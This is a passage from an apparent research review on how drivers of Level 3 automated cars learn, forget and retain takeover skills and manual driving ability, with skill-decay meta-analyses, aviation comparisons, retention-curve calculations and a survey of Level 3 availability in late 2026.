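Customers' earlier experience should affect what the course covers more than how long it lasts. A salesperson can ask which systems the customer has used and then explain what will be different. A Level 2 owner most needs to know that only Level 3 allows them to look away and that the car may be in fully manual mode after a takeover. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. But their own participants still made mistakes after hearing an explanation, so customers should try changing between modes as well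 as hear about it.

No one knows whether older drivers or owners of Level 2 cars need more or fewer practice takeovers than other people. Under the assumptions used above, a study would need about 140 drivers in each group to detect a half-second difference in how much the two groups improve. Clark's study had 35 drivers in total, the Newcastle experiments had 76 and the Gothenburg study had 16. Until someone runs a larger experiment, carmakers have no good evidence for giving either group a different number of practice takeovers.

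## Estimating how fast takeover readiness fades

Drivers will lose some of the benefit of practice takeovers before they need it, no matter how much they practice. A driver who trains in March may not face a first urgent takeover until the following January. Retention is the share of the improvement that remains after such a gap. If training made the driver one second faster and 0.6 seconds of that gain are left in January, retention is 60 percent.

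### What a driver can lose

Drivers can forget the sequence of actions in a takeover: put the phone down, look at the road and mirrors, take the wheel, and choose a maneuver. Most people still drive manually on other trips, which should preserve their ability to steer and brake as long as they keep up their ordinary driving skill. But manual driving gives them no practice in switching quickly from a film to a traffic scene they haven't been watching.

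Drivers can also forget what the signals mean and where the system's limits lie. In Beggiato's road study, drivers forgot limits they had not encountered within two months. Their expectation that a takeover request will come probably fades fastest.

A single reminder can restore most of the knowledge, because one sentence on the display can explain what an alarm means. It can also revive the expectation for a while, though a driver who is 40 minutes into a film has probably stopped thinking about a message from the start of the trip. It is least likely to restore the sequence of actions, which drivers must perform under time pressure. Even so, the written description in Hergeth's experiment improved first takeovers, so a reminder may help people who have never practiced.

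### Retests after two and three weeks

Researchers have seldom retested takeovers after more than a week. Two simulator experiments did so, but neither measured how much drivers had lost.

*First encounters with the automated vehicle* brought 32 people back after three weeks to drive a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Half had taken a tutorial during their first drive, and the others had received the same information beforehand. At the retest, both groups understood the system adequately, but the tutorial group coped better with a silent failure, so the way people learn can still matter three weeks later. Comparing the groups doesn't show how much either had forgotten, though.

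In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (2020), 38 people learned to use a partially automated car from a brochure or from a tutor that spoke to them as they drove. The car gave no takeover requests, so drivers had to judge for themselves when to switch the automation off. In a second session, they made the wrong choice in 19 percent of the scenarios. Two weeks later, 22 of them returned and made the wrong choice in 17 percent of similar scenarios.

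This is mildly encouraging because two weeks without practice produced no visible loss. However, 16 people didn't return, and those who did had already faced much the same situations. One of the paper's peer reviewers was struck by how much the brochure group seemed to have learned just from experiencing the automation. And the experiment tested when people switch the automation off, not how they respond to an alarm.

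### How fast people lose other skills

Takeover research doesn't yet provide a rate of forgetting, so the best evidence comes from other tasks. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results covering 8,719 people who learned a task, went without practice and then took a test. It measured the change as *d*, the average score after the gap minus the average score right after training, divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of −1 means that the average fell by one standard deviation.

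| Time without practice | Number of results | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

People lost about one standard deviation within a week, but their performance did not decline steadily after that. They can't have recovered a skill between the second week and the third month without practicing it, so the ups and downs probably come from differences between the tasks and studies in each row. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a forgetting curve but decided the data were unsuitable.

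Their abstract gives a *d* of −1.4 for gaps of more than a year, slightly worse than the −1.27 in their detailed results. If scores follow a normal distribution, −1.4 means that the average person did worse after the gap than 92 percent of people had done right after training. They instead interpret it as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

The size of the loss also depended on the task and on the test:

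| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | physical: −0.75 | cognitive: −1.15 |
| What the test measured | speed: −0.32 | accuracy: −1.00 |
| Test conditions | same as in training: −0.94 | different: −2.07 |

A takeover combines physical and cognitive work. If the same pattern holds, drivers will still reach for the wheel quickly after they have become worse at deciding what to do with it. An experiment that measures only takeover time would then underestimate how much they have forgotten. The last row is a reason for caution about training in a dealership or simulator, because drivers have to take over on a road. But it rests on only four results with different conditions, and all of these comparisons mix short gaps with long ones.

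Arthur and colleagues also examined overlearning, which means continuing to practice after reaching the required standard. For example, someone who needs ten attempts to perform a task without error might do five more. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on retention, and Arthur and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Driskell that found a moderate benefit. In their own data, the amount of overlearning made little difference, but only 30 of the 178 results included this information, and the amounts were too similar for a good test. The result therefore doesn't justify ending training after a driver's first good takeover.

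*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on much more evidence (1,344 results from 457 reports) and covers only skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month, while speed and mixed measures fell by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures.

This is far slower than a loss of one standard deviation within a week. Part of the reason may be that Arthur and colleagues included purely mental tasks. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, estimates that the initial gains disappear after one to two and a half years. It appears to be an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, so it isn't independent support.

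The 2025 meta-analysis also includes a warning against confusing what people have retained with what they relearn during the test. If drivers return after three months and take over four times, only the first takeover measures retention. It partly retrains them for the other three, so the average of all four overestimates how much they retained.

### How similar other emergencies are

Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. Resuscitation and urgent takeovers are both rare, start suddenly and allow little time. But resuscitation also requires movements that students otherwise never make, such as chest compressions, whereas drivers steer and brake all the time. A pass rate also doesn't measure how much skill remains, since a student can fail after forgetting only part of the procedure. The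 5 percent figure is probably too low for the movements in a takeover, but it may be realistic for knowledge that drivers never use.

Skill at other rarely used procedures can fade sooner. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) describe significant losses within a few weeks on many tasks, and note that researchers had observed such losses in astronauts, chemical operators and army riflemen.

A scheduled retest may also overstate retention, because drivers expect it. In Landman's experiment, even pilots who had just had refresher training did worse when the stall was unexpected.

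Vidotto, Tagliabue and Tira (2015) report more hopeful results in *Long-lasting virtual motorcycle-riding trainer effectiveness*. They retested young moped riders one year after training them to recognize hazards in a simulator, and the riders avoided accidents better than they had a year earlier. Untrained riders, who had also been riding for the past year, began at about the level of the trained group's first sessions. Some of the trained group's advantage could come from knowing the simulator, but what they learned about hazards seems to have lasted.

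All of these riders had kept riding, so the study shows how long the benefits of hazard training can last when people use it regularly. It is weaker evidence about an urgent takeover that a driver has practiced only once. A benefit that lasts in young riders also may not last in every group. Teasdale, Simoneau and colleagues (2016), in *Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairments Show Less Driving Errors*, found that simulator training reduced errors but that the improvement didn't last in the long term.

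### A simple retention curve

A common way to describe forgetting is the exponential curve

*R*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *t* is the time since the last practice, and *R*(*t*) is the share of the gain that remains. The time constant *τ* sets how fast drivers forget. Half of the gain is left after 0.69 × *τ*, and 37 percent is left after *τ*. The curve assumes that drivers lose the same percentage of the remaining gain each month.

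Nobody has measured *τ* for takeovers, so both values in this example are assumptions. Nine months is close to the 9.4 months implied by losing half the gain in accuracy after 6.5 months. Three months is a guess for drivers who have had only one or two takeovers and so never learned the skill thoroughly.

| Time since last practice | Retention if *τ* = 3 months (assumption) | Retention if *τ* = 9 months (assumption) |
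|---|---|---|
| One week | 93% | 97% |
| Three months | 37% | 72% |
| One year | 2% | 26% |

Suppose the gain is one second, the average difference between first and second takeovers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Under either assumption, almost all of that gain remains after a week, but only 0.02 to 0.26 seconds remain after a year. If a takeover counts as close to a first one once less than half the gain remains, drivers reach that point after about two months under the faster-fading assumption and six months under the slower one.

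The shape of the curve matters too. The 2025 meta-analysis describes a constant loss per month, which gives a straight line rather than an exponential. If half of the gain is lost after 6.5 months, 77 percent of it remains after three months on the straight line and 73 percent on the exponential. After a year, 8 percent remains on the straight line and 28 percent on the exponential.

A single curve may also overestimate how much drivers retain, because it treats the whole gain as skill. Expectation might explain about half of the one-second gap. If that half disappears within a day and the rest fades with a *τ* of nine months, drivers keep 0.36 seconds of the gain after three months instead of 0.72.

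To estimate *τ*, researchers could train a group of drivers, wait, and compare their first takeover at the retest with that of an untrained group. Dividing the remaining advantage by the original one gives *R*, and then

*τ* = −*t* / ln *R*.

If 60 percent of the gain is left after three months, *τ* is 5.9 months. But the estimate would be very imprecise. With 140 drivers in each group and the standard deviation of 1.5 seconds assumed earlier, a remaining advantage of half a second has a margin of error of ±0.35 seconds. Even if the original gain were known to be exactly one second, *τ* could be between 1.6 and 18 months.

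Researchers could improve on this by matching the groups, as Wijlens, Zaal and Pool did in an experiment on manual flying. They trained 38 beginners to control an aircraft's roll and pitch, used their training performance to form three comparable groups, and retested one of the groups after six months without practice. Matching makes it less likely that groups differ at the retest because one learned more during training.

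### Refreshing the skill

A refresher resets the clock. If each one restores the full gain, average retention between refreshers that are *T* months apart is

(*τ* / *T*) × (1 − exp(−*T*/*τ*)).

| Refresher interval | Average retention if *τ* = 3 months | Average retention if *τ* = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 85% | 95% |
| Three months | 63% | 85% |
| One year | 25% | 55% |

A yearly refresher is therefore reasonable only if forgetting is slow, while one every three months preserves more than half of the gain whether forgetting is slow or fast. These figures are upper limits, because a refresher may not restore the full gain. Tatel cites research on soldiers who operated tank guns and missile launchers, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore forgotten procedures.

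One option is spaced practice, which spreads the sessions over weeks or months. Psychologists have found that people remember more this way in many kinds of learning, but Arthur and colleagues did not analyze spacing, and the takeover studies show little beyond gains from one day to the next. Drivers would have to return to a simulator or use a headset at home, and some would feel dizzy. But they could practice urgent takeovers without putting anyone on the road at risk, which they can't do with a drill in traffic or a message on the display.

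It would be cheaper for the car to schedule practice takeovers, for example once a month on a quiet stretch of motorway. Rydström and colleagues found that routine takeovers on the road become faster with exposure, so such drills should at least keep the movements fluent. Each drill takes only a minute, but it hands control in real traffic to a driver who may have been reading, when there is no immediate need for a takeover.

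Drills could also teach drivers to ignore the alarm. If a driver has one drill a month and one genuine urgent request in ten years, there are 120 drills for every real emergency, so the driver has good reason to assume that any alarm is another drill. The car could avoid this by announcing each drill and then sounding the same alarm it uses in emergencies. Drivers would still learn to connect the sound with the takeover movements, but they would hear it unannounced only when there was a reason. They would not practice responding to surprise, which is an acceptable drawback on a public road.

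Training can also make drivers take over when they don't need to. In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, the group trained with the tutor switched off the automation needlessly 15 times two weeks after training, compared with seven times in the brochure group. However, the tutor group left it on in dangerous situations only twice, compared with six times in the brochure group. This may be a good trade-off in a Level 2 car, but a Level 3 driver who keeps taking over without a request loses much of the system's benefit and adds handovers that would not otherwise occur.

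Short reminders before activation require the least effort. The car could display one of the system's limits, as Beggiato suggests, or prompt the driver to recall a routine such as CHAT. The University of Nottingham (2020) compares CHAT to "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", a sequence British drivers know by heart, and presents CHAT as a way for drivers to remember and apply what they have learned. However, Shaw and colleagues tested CHAT only shortly after training, so its value as a memory aid after several months is unproven.

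A ten-second reminder before each of 400 trips a year would take more than an hour in total, so it would be better to show it only after a long gap without a takeover. Reminders may also make people watch the road more than Level 3 requires, although this effect would probably wear off during the trip.

A carmaker could combine these methods by giving drivers a reminder after every long gap, an announced drill every month or two if they have had no routine takeovers, and a headset session with urgent hazards at least twice a year. No experiment has tested such a program. The headset session is most worth testing first because it is the only part in which drivers practice the decisions that an urgent takeover requires.

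### Whether routine takeovers keep drivers ready for urgent ones

A commuter who takes over at the same motorway exit every working day gets more than 200 practice takeovers a year without extra training. They should therefore remember the movements and what the usual signal means. This practice would be a strong reason to rely on drivers' learning if it also preserved their ability to deal with a wreck.

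Evidence from medicine suggests that working in the same profession every day does not maintain every skill in it. Tatel cites a study in which physicians performed better at procedures they used often, with a correlation of 0.60 between exposure and skill, though physicians may also do more of what they are good at. In another, military physicians returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had rarely carried out while away, although they had been working as doctors. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean lower skill, however.

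A routine takeover leaves out the hardest parts of an urgent one. The commuter taking over at an exit never has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds or choose between braking and steering.

Drivers could even learn the wrong habit from routine takeovers. Someone who has responded to hundreds of requests by first finishing a message, without bad consequences, may do the same when only five seconds are available. A clearly different alarm for urgent requests would reduce this risk, but drivers would hear it so rarely that they might forget what it means. Announced drills would help with this too.

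The Nottingham commuting study can't show whether routine takeovers helped, because no unpracticed group faced the same emergency. A better test would train everyone in urgent takeovers, then have two groups use automation for three months, one making routine takeovers and the other using a car that parks itself, so that no routine takeovers are needed. If, in a final urgent takeover, the first group were still 0.6 seconds faster than before training and the second 0.4 seconds faster, the routine takeovers would have preserved 0.2 seconds of the gain.

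Until researchers run such a test, a safety case should use a separate value of *t* for each part of the skill. For the commuter's reach for the wheel, *t* is one day. For deciding what to do when a wreck appears, *t* is the time since the last urgent takeover or realistic practice, which may be as long as the driver has owned the car. With a *τ* of three months, retention is 99 percent after a day and 2 percent after a year.

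## Judging whether manual driving skill erodes

Drivers who have forgotten the takeover routine can still rely on years of ordinary driving experience once they have their hands on the wheel. But people whose cars drive themselves along the motorway every day get less ordinary driving practice, and over months or years they could become worse drivers.

People may drive badly after using automation for two reasons. One is an after-effect, a brief disturbance that follows an automated stretch. The driver's feet may be away from the pedals, they may have lost track of the traffic, or their first steering movements may be too large. This passes within seconds or minutes of manual driving. The other is loss of skill, which builds up over months with little practice and would show even at the start of a trip made without automation.

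### After-effects on a test track

In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) measured after-effects in a real car. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a test track at up to about 70 km/h. A second driver in the back seat simulated the automation while participants played a game on a tablet, once for 4.5 minutes and once for 14. About half had the longer stretch first. Each stretch ended with a takeover request. Five to seven seconds later, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed simulated road works, where participants had to steer between cones. They had already driven through the cones manually twice, once for practice and once as a baseline.

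| Average | Manual baseline | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time to the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 18.0 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 18.9 m/s |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering no later than they had in manual driving. Most of the extra takeover time after 14 minutes came from four drivers who released the two steering-wheel buttons too soon and had to press them again. Without these four, the average takeover time was 3.12 seconds.

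Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers slowed slightly while they looked for the accelerator, then sped up to catch the car ahead. Taking the same curve 5 percent faster raises sideways acceleration by about 11 percent. Higher speed could therefore explain up to three-quarters of the increase after the short stretch and half of it after the long one, which leaves little that poorer steering might explain. However, drivers always did the manual baseline first, so they knew the cones better by the time they used the automation. This could have hidden part of an after-effect.

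In the real-car experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, accelerations were at most about 1.4 times as high as in manual driving. In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues with BMW employees, they were two to three times as high. In the simulator, the hazard appeared together with the takeover request, so the experiment compared drivers who already had their hands on the wheel with drivers who still had to reach for it. At least part of the after-effect in such experiments is the time drivers need to get into position. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining difference came from using a real car.

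Attention takes longer to recover. In the doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, which covers four experiments on test tracks and public roads, Pipkorn (2022) could not confirm the severe after-effects seen in simulators. But for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving.

### Why after-effects are poor evidence of lost skill

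Drivers don't lose skills built over years in just 14 minutes, but "worse driving after automation" can describe either an after-effect or a loss of skill. Experiments on skill loss take months, compared with an afternoon for after-effects, so writers looking for evidence of skill loss mostly find studies of after-effects.

DEKRA's *Automation in the road goods transport sector*, for example, reports that drivers need between 2 and 20 seconds to take over and predicts that in the long term they will forget their skills or never acquire them, but the takeover times don't support that prediction. *With an autonomous vehicle, do you need to learn how to drive?*, an article by the mapping company HERE, starts from a study in which people drove worse just after switching off the automation. That result doesn't show whether people need to learn to drive.

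Confusing a temporary after-effect of automated driving with a loss of skill can lead to the wrong remedy. A longer time budget helps with an after-effect, because the driver needs only a little time to recover. A driver who has lost skill would still be driving badly ten minutes later and needs practice.

Habits from assisted driving can also carry over into manual driving. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite an experiment by Miller and Boyle in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual control. These drivers could still watch the road, so a reminder might help them more than driving lessons.

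### Bainbridge's argument

The main argument for expecting skill loss comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about people who oversee automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to handle the rest, including failures of the automation. People keep a skill by using it, but the automation now does the everyday work that used to give operators practice, and the more reliable it is, the less practice they get. When it fails, they have to take over with weaker skills, in a situation that is probably harder than normal because something has gone wrong.

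Bainbridge's argument applies to thinking as well as physical control. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) notes that airlines therefore use simulators to train pilots both to fly manually and to diagnose faults.

How well the argument applies to driving depends on what practice the automation removes. A driver who lets the car handle an hour of motorway driving loses an hour of practice at judging gaps, checking mirrors and anticipating what other drivers will do, but little practice at avoiding crashes, because an hour on the motorway seldom includes an emergency. If Bainbridge is right, the everyday skills should deteriorate most.

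### What airline pilots keep and lose

The best evidence from aviation fits this expectation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

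Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years of using automation, so some of the weaknesses may have been there from the start. Hand-flying skill can also fade if pilots practice too rarely. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a case of skill degradation. The automation handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. But the contributing cause that the article quotes from the accident report is the crew's lack of training in manual handling at high altitude. That makes the accident weaker evidence of skill erosion, because automation can't erode a skill the crew never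 learned.

### From the cockpit to the car

Steering and braking correspond roughly to flying by hand. Reading traffic, which means noticing a car closing fast from behind, expecting a truck to pull out, and remembering who is in the next lane, corresponds to keeping track of the flight. If drivers lose skills in the same order as pilots, someone who uses Level 3 heavily would still hold the lane well but might miss a car alongside, a problem that an experiment on an empty road would not reveal.

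The comparison has limits, and some of them suggest that drivers are worse off. According to scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, pilots have to pass regular tests and fly a certain number of hours manually. This recurrent training may be why their hand-flying skill held up, and most drivers get no comparable training. Pilots also fly in less dense traffic and usually have more time to work out what is wrong, while a driver approaching a wreck may not have another five seconds.

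Drivers, however, steer and brake for themselves during at least part of most trips, while an airline pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes around takeoff and landing. Evidence from pilots could therefore exaggerate how much vehicle-control skill drivers would lose.

### People who have hardly driven for a long time

People who have stopped driving altogether show what can happen without practice. Trösterer, Weingartner and colleagues (2016) surveyed such people online in *You Never Forget How to Drive*. SECAN-Lab's project page *Driver Questionniares* describes a questionnaire for frequent drivers and people who have had a long break from driving. The researchers based it on the Driving Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks how often people make particular errors or break rules, and the Driver Skill Inventory, in which people rate their own abilities.

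Team member Alexander Meschtscherjakov told scilog that people with little recent practice felt fairly confident about following traffic rules but less confident about reacting to danger. Overtaking a truck, for example, made them uncomfortable. The project's later paper, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), concludes from the survey that learning to drive had a greater effect than losing practice.

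This is mildly reassuring for experienced drivers, but the survey recorded what people thought of their driving, not how well they drove. People may not realize they have become slow to spot hazards, and a nervous driver may still drive well. People who give up driving may also have been less confident before they stopped.

Automation users should lose less skill than these people because they still drive manually on other roads. But a Level 3 owner who travels by car every day has less reason to suspect a problem than someone returning to driving after two years, who knows they are out of practice. The returning driver can also start on quiet streets, while the Level 3 owner can't choose where an urgent takeover happens.

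### What heavy users report

Recent studies of people who regularly use assistance or Level 2 systems offer only indirect evidence. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers whose cars had at least three assistance functions. Some felt their driving skills had declined, mostly in parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse into a parking space properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera.

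One would expect skill loss to appear first in parking, because a driver with a camera can use it every time and never practice without it. But she might have struggled because she missed a familiar tool, not because she had lost a skill, and nobody had tested her parking before she had the camera.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users who had used Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for an average of 26.8 months. Loss of driving skill was one of the themes, meaning at least five people raised it. The researchers recruited users through Tesla forums and similar online communities, and 91 percent were men, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is among owners in general.

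Longer field trials have measured changes in how drivers use automation rather than changes in their manual skill. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied how drivers' disengagement changed over four weeks with partial automation. If drivers look away more while the system is on, that does not show that they have become worse at driving without it. These studies therefore give reasons to look for skill loss but do not estimate its size.

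### How much manual driving remains

The strongest reason to doubt that experienced drivers will lose much skill is that Level 3 systems work only in limited conditions. In the simulated Nottingham commute, people drove manually for ten minutes of a 30-minute trip. Someone who made that trip twice a day on 220 days would drive manually for about 73 hours a year, compared with 220 hours without automation. That is probably enough to maintain basic steering and braking skills.

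But those 73 hours would all be on the roads before and after the dual carriageway. The driver would get almost no practice at changing lanes in fast traffic or watching for vehicles approaching from behind, the skills an urgent takeover on that road would require. The argument also weakens as carmakers extend automation to more roads and worse weather.

New drivers have less skill to fall back on. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* reports that new drivers felt their steering, gear changing and road positioning improve substantially after they began driving on their own. The researchers infer that even simple control skills may not be fully automatic when training ends. A driver who hands much of the driving to automation at this stage could miss the practice needed to finish learning.

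Suppose a new driver covers 8,000 km in the first year, including 3,200 km on motorways, and the car drives itself for three-quarters of the motorway distance. The driver still gets 5,600 km of manual practice, but only 800 km of it on motorways. At that rate, they would need four years to get the motorway practice that a new driver who covers the same distance manually gets in one.

The 2018 paper concludes that initial learning matters more than later breaks. If so, how people first learn to drive deserves more attention than skill loss among experienced drivers. One of the Australian interviewees also thought people should learn to drive without assistance first. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, considers targeted training for partly self-driving cars useful but notes that opinions are divided on whether to change the driving test.

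### Measuring erosion over a year

To find out whether skill erodes, researchers have to test people before they start using automation, follow them for a year and compare them with non-users who drive the same total distance. Buyers of automated cars may enjoy driving less than others do, so it would be best to lend everyone the same car and switch on Level 3 for a randomly chosen half. In a similar but smaller study, the AAA Foundation, an American road safety research organization, used research vehicles to train 30 drivers who were new to Level 2 and studied them over several weeks, including test drives with and without automation. A study of skill loss would need to last longer and include a group that never uses the automation.

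Each test should be a fully manual drive on a day when the participant hasn't used automation. This rules out after-effects of automated driving and keeps the test from also measuring how much the takeover routine has faded. The route should include busy motorway traffic, and researchers should record how well drivers hold their lane, how soon they notice a car approaching from behind, and whether they choose safe gaps when changing lanes.

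The estimated effect of automation is

*E* = (*U*₁ − *U*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀),

where *U* is the users' average result and *N* that of the non-users, before (0) and after (1) the year. Suppose users take 2.0 seconds to notice an approaching car at the start and 2.3 seconds a year later, while non-users improve from 2.0 to 1.9 seconds because they have done the test before. The effect is then 0.4 seconds. Testing only the users would have given 0.3 seconds, because their own familiarity with the test hides part of the loss.

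A second comparison group could show whether lost practice is the cause. If users travel 15,000 km a year and drive 9,000 km of it themselves, this group should drive only 9,000 km in total, on a mix of roads similar to those the users drive manually. If both groups decline equally, lack of practice is enough to explain the loss. If the users decline more, they have probably also picked up habits such as looking away for too long.

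As in the earlier sample-size example, detecting a difference of one-third of a standard deviation takes about 140 people in each group, or 175 if a fifth drop out during the year. Researchers should also repeat the test after ten minutes of manual driving. If the users have caught up by then, the loss would hardly matter on an ordinary manual trip, but it could still matter in an urgent takeover, when drivers have no time to warm up.

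## Calculating what learning is worth when takeovers are rare

How much learning, forgetting and lost practice matter on the road depends on how often drivers face an urgent takeover. A driver who has one every month keeps learning from them, while a driver who has only one in ten years has to rely on ordinary driving skill and whatever they remember of their training. Counting takeovers in privately owned Level 3 cars would be the best way to find out which driver is typical, but there are few such cars, and nobody seems to have published a count.

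### Level 3 cars in late 2026

At the start of 2026, only two carmakers offered Level 3 in Germany, and both have since dropped it for now. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW had offered it in the 7 Series since March 2024 for €6,000 extra, and Mercedes-Benz offered it in the S-Class and EQS. Drivers could read or watch a film in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h in the BMW and 95 km/h in the Mercedes. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported in February that BMW would discontinue its system with the 7 Series facelift in late April. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported in November that BMW blames weak demand but is still developing the technology.

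Mercedes also sold the only certified Level 3 system in the United States. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Owners paid for the hardware, plus $2,500 a year to use it. A Mercedes spokesperson expects a more useful system in two or three years.

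Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before any customer could buy it. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an analysis by the data company Mobility Global, which blames Level 3's narrow operating range, high cost and people not using it often enough.

The rules have not become stricter. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues note in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that Regulation 157 remains in force for more than 50 contracting parties and now also covers heavy vehicles. European carmakers are moving to more capable Level 2 systems instead of Level 3. On 20 November 2026, Mercedes announced German approval for assisted driving from one address to another, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*.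 Drivers must supervise this system throughout, so it will produce no Level 3 takeovers.

In China, by contrast, the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* describes a BAIC model that can drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, and a Changan model that can do so at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* calls this an approval for sale. But in February 2026, a Changan manager said in AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* that private customers could not yet buy the cars and could only book a ride through a taxi app.

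Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Volkswagen began testing in Hefei in October 2026 and aims to make its first deliveries in the second half of 2027. In December BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Neither permit allows the company to sell Level 3 cars.

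Most Level 3 users at the end of 2026 are therefore probably private owners of discontinued BMW and Mercedes systems or drivers employed in Chinese pilot projects. The two groups may learn very differently. An owner might use the system in an occasional traffic jam, while an employed driver could have more takeovers in a month than the owner has in years.

### Estimating how often drivers take over

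Routine takeovers are frequent, and their rate depends largely on where the system works. A traffic-jam system hands back control when the jam clears or the motorway ends (Kremer, Hamidi and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of SAE Level 3 Driving Functions on European Roads*). BMW's system didn't work at road works or toll plazas, in rain or below 3 °C, according to BMWBLOG, so a shower could end an automated drive. The BAIC car requests a takeover if the driver closes their eyes for long, unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat.

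Someone who made the simulated Nottingham commute twice a day, 220 days a year, would have at least 440 routine takeovers, or three per hour of automated driving. Drivers in the six-session experiment by Metz and colleagues had about seven takeover requests per hour, but the researchers had built the system's limits into the route to get enough data.

The rate of urgent takeovers is unknown. *Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (2024) calls it unclear and cites an assumption that emergency requests will become rarer, and scheduled ones more common, as sensors improve. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a hazard analysis that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions in an automated lane keeping system, but this kind of analysis doesn't measure how often such actions occur. The requests in their own road experiment can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the experimenters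 triggered some of them at random.

L3Pilot, the European project, came closest to measuring one. Its motorway tests involved 481 people and 400,000 km of driving, about half of it manual for comparison (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022, *Open Data Supplementing Information*). Kremer and colleagues wrote that the project would analyze the frequency of takeover requests in detail. But the project's public driving data cover only free driving, following another vehicle, traffic jams and lane changes. The carmakers also shared their data on condition that nobody could use them to compare their systems.

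Even a published count might not have shown how rare urgent takeovers are. The project delivered 2,267 hours of motorway data for processing. If half of those hours, about 1,100, were automated and included no urgent takeover, the data would rule out only rates above 0.0027 per hour. That limit is 3/1,100, because the chance of seeing no urgent takeover in *H* hours at a rate of *r* per hour is exp(−*rH*), which falls below 5 percent once *rH* exceeds 3. A commuter with 147 hours of automated driving a year could still have 0.4 urgent takeovers a year, or four in ten years. The project would have needed about 44,000 automated hours without an urgent takeover to show that the rate is below one in 100 years of commuting.

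The cars were also prototypes, and 143 of the 481 people were professional or safety drivers. A rate from this project would still be better evidence than two other kinds of count that writers sometimes use:

- **Test-fleet reports.** Li and colleagues cite 272 cases in Google's 2015 report in which a self-driving test car immediately handed control to its driver because its detection technology had failed. Those drivers were supervising prototypes, so the figure shows how mature the technology was in 2015, not how often the owner of an approved Level 3 car will have to take over.
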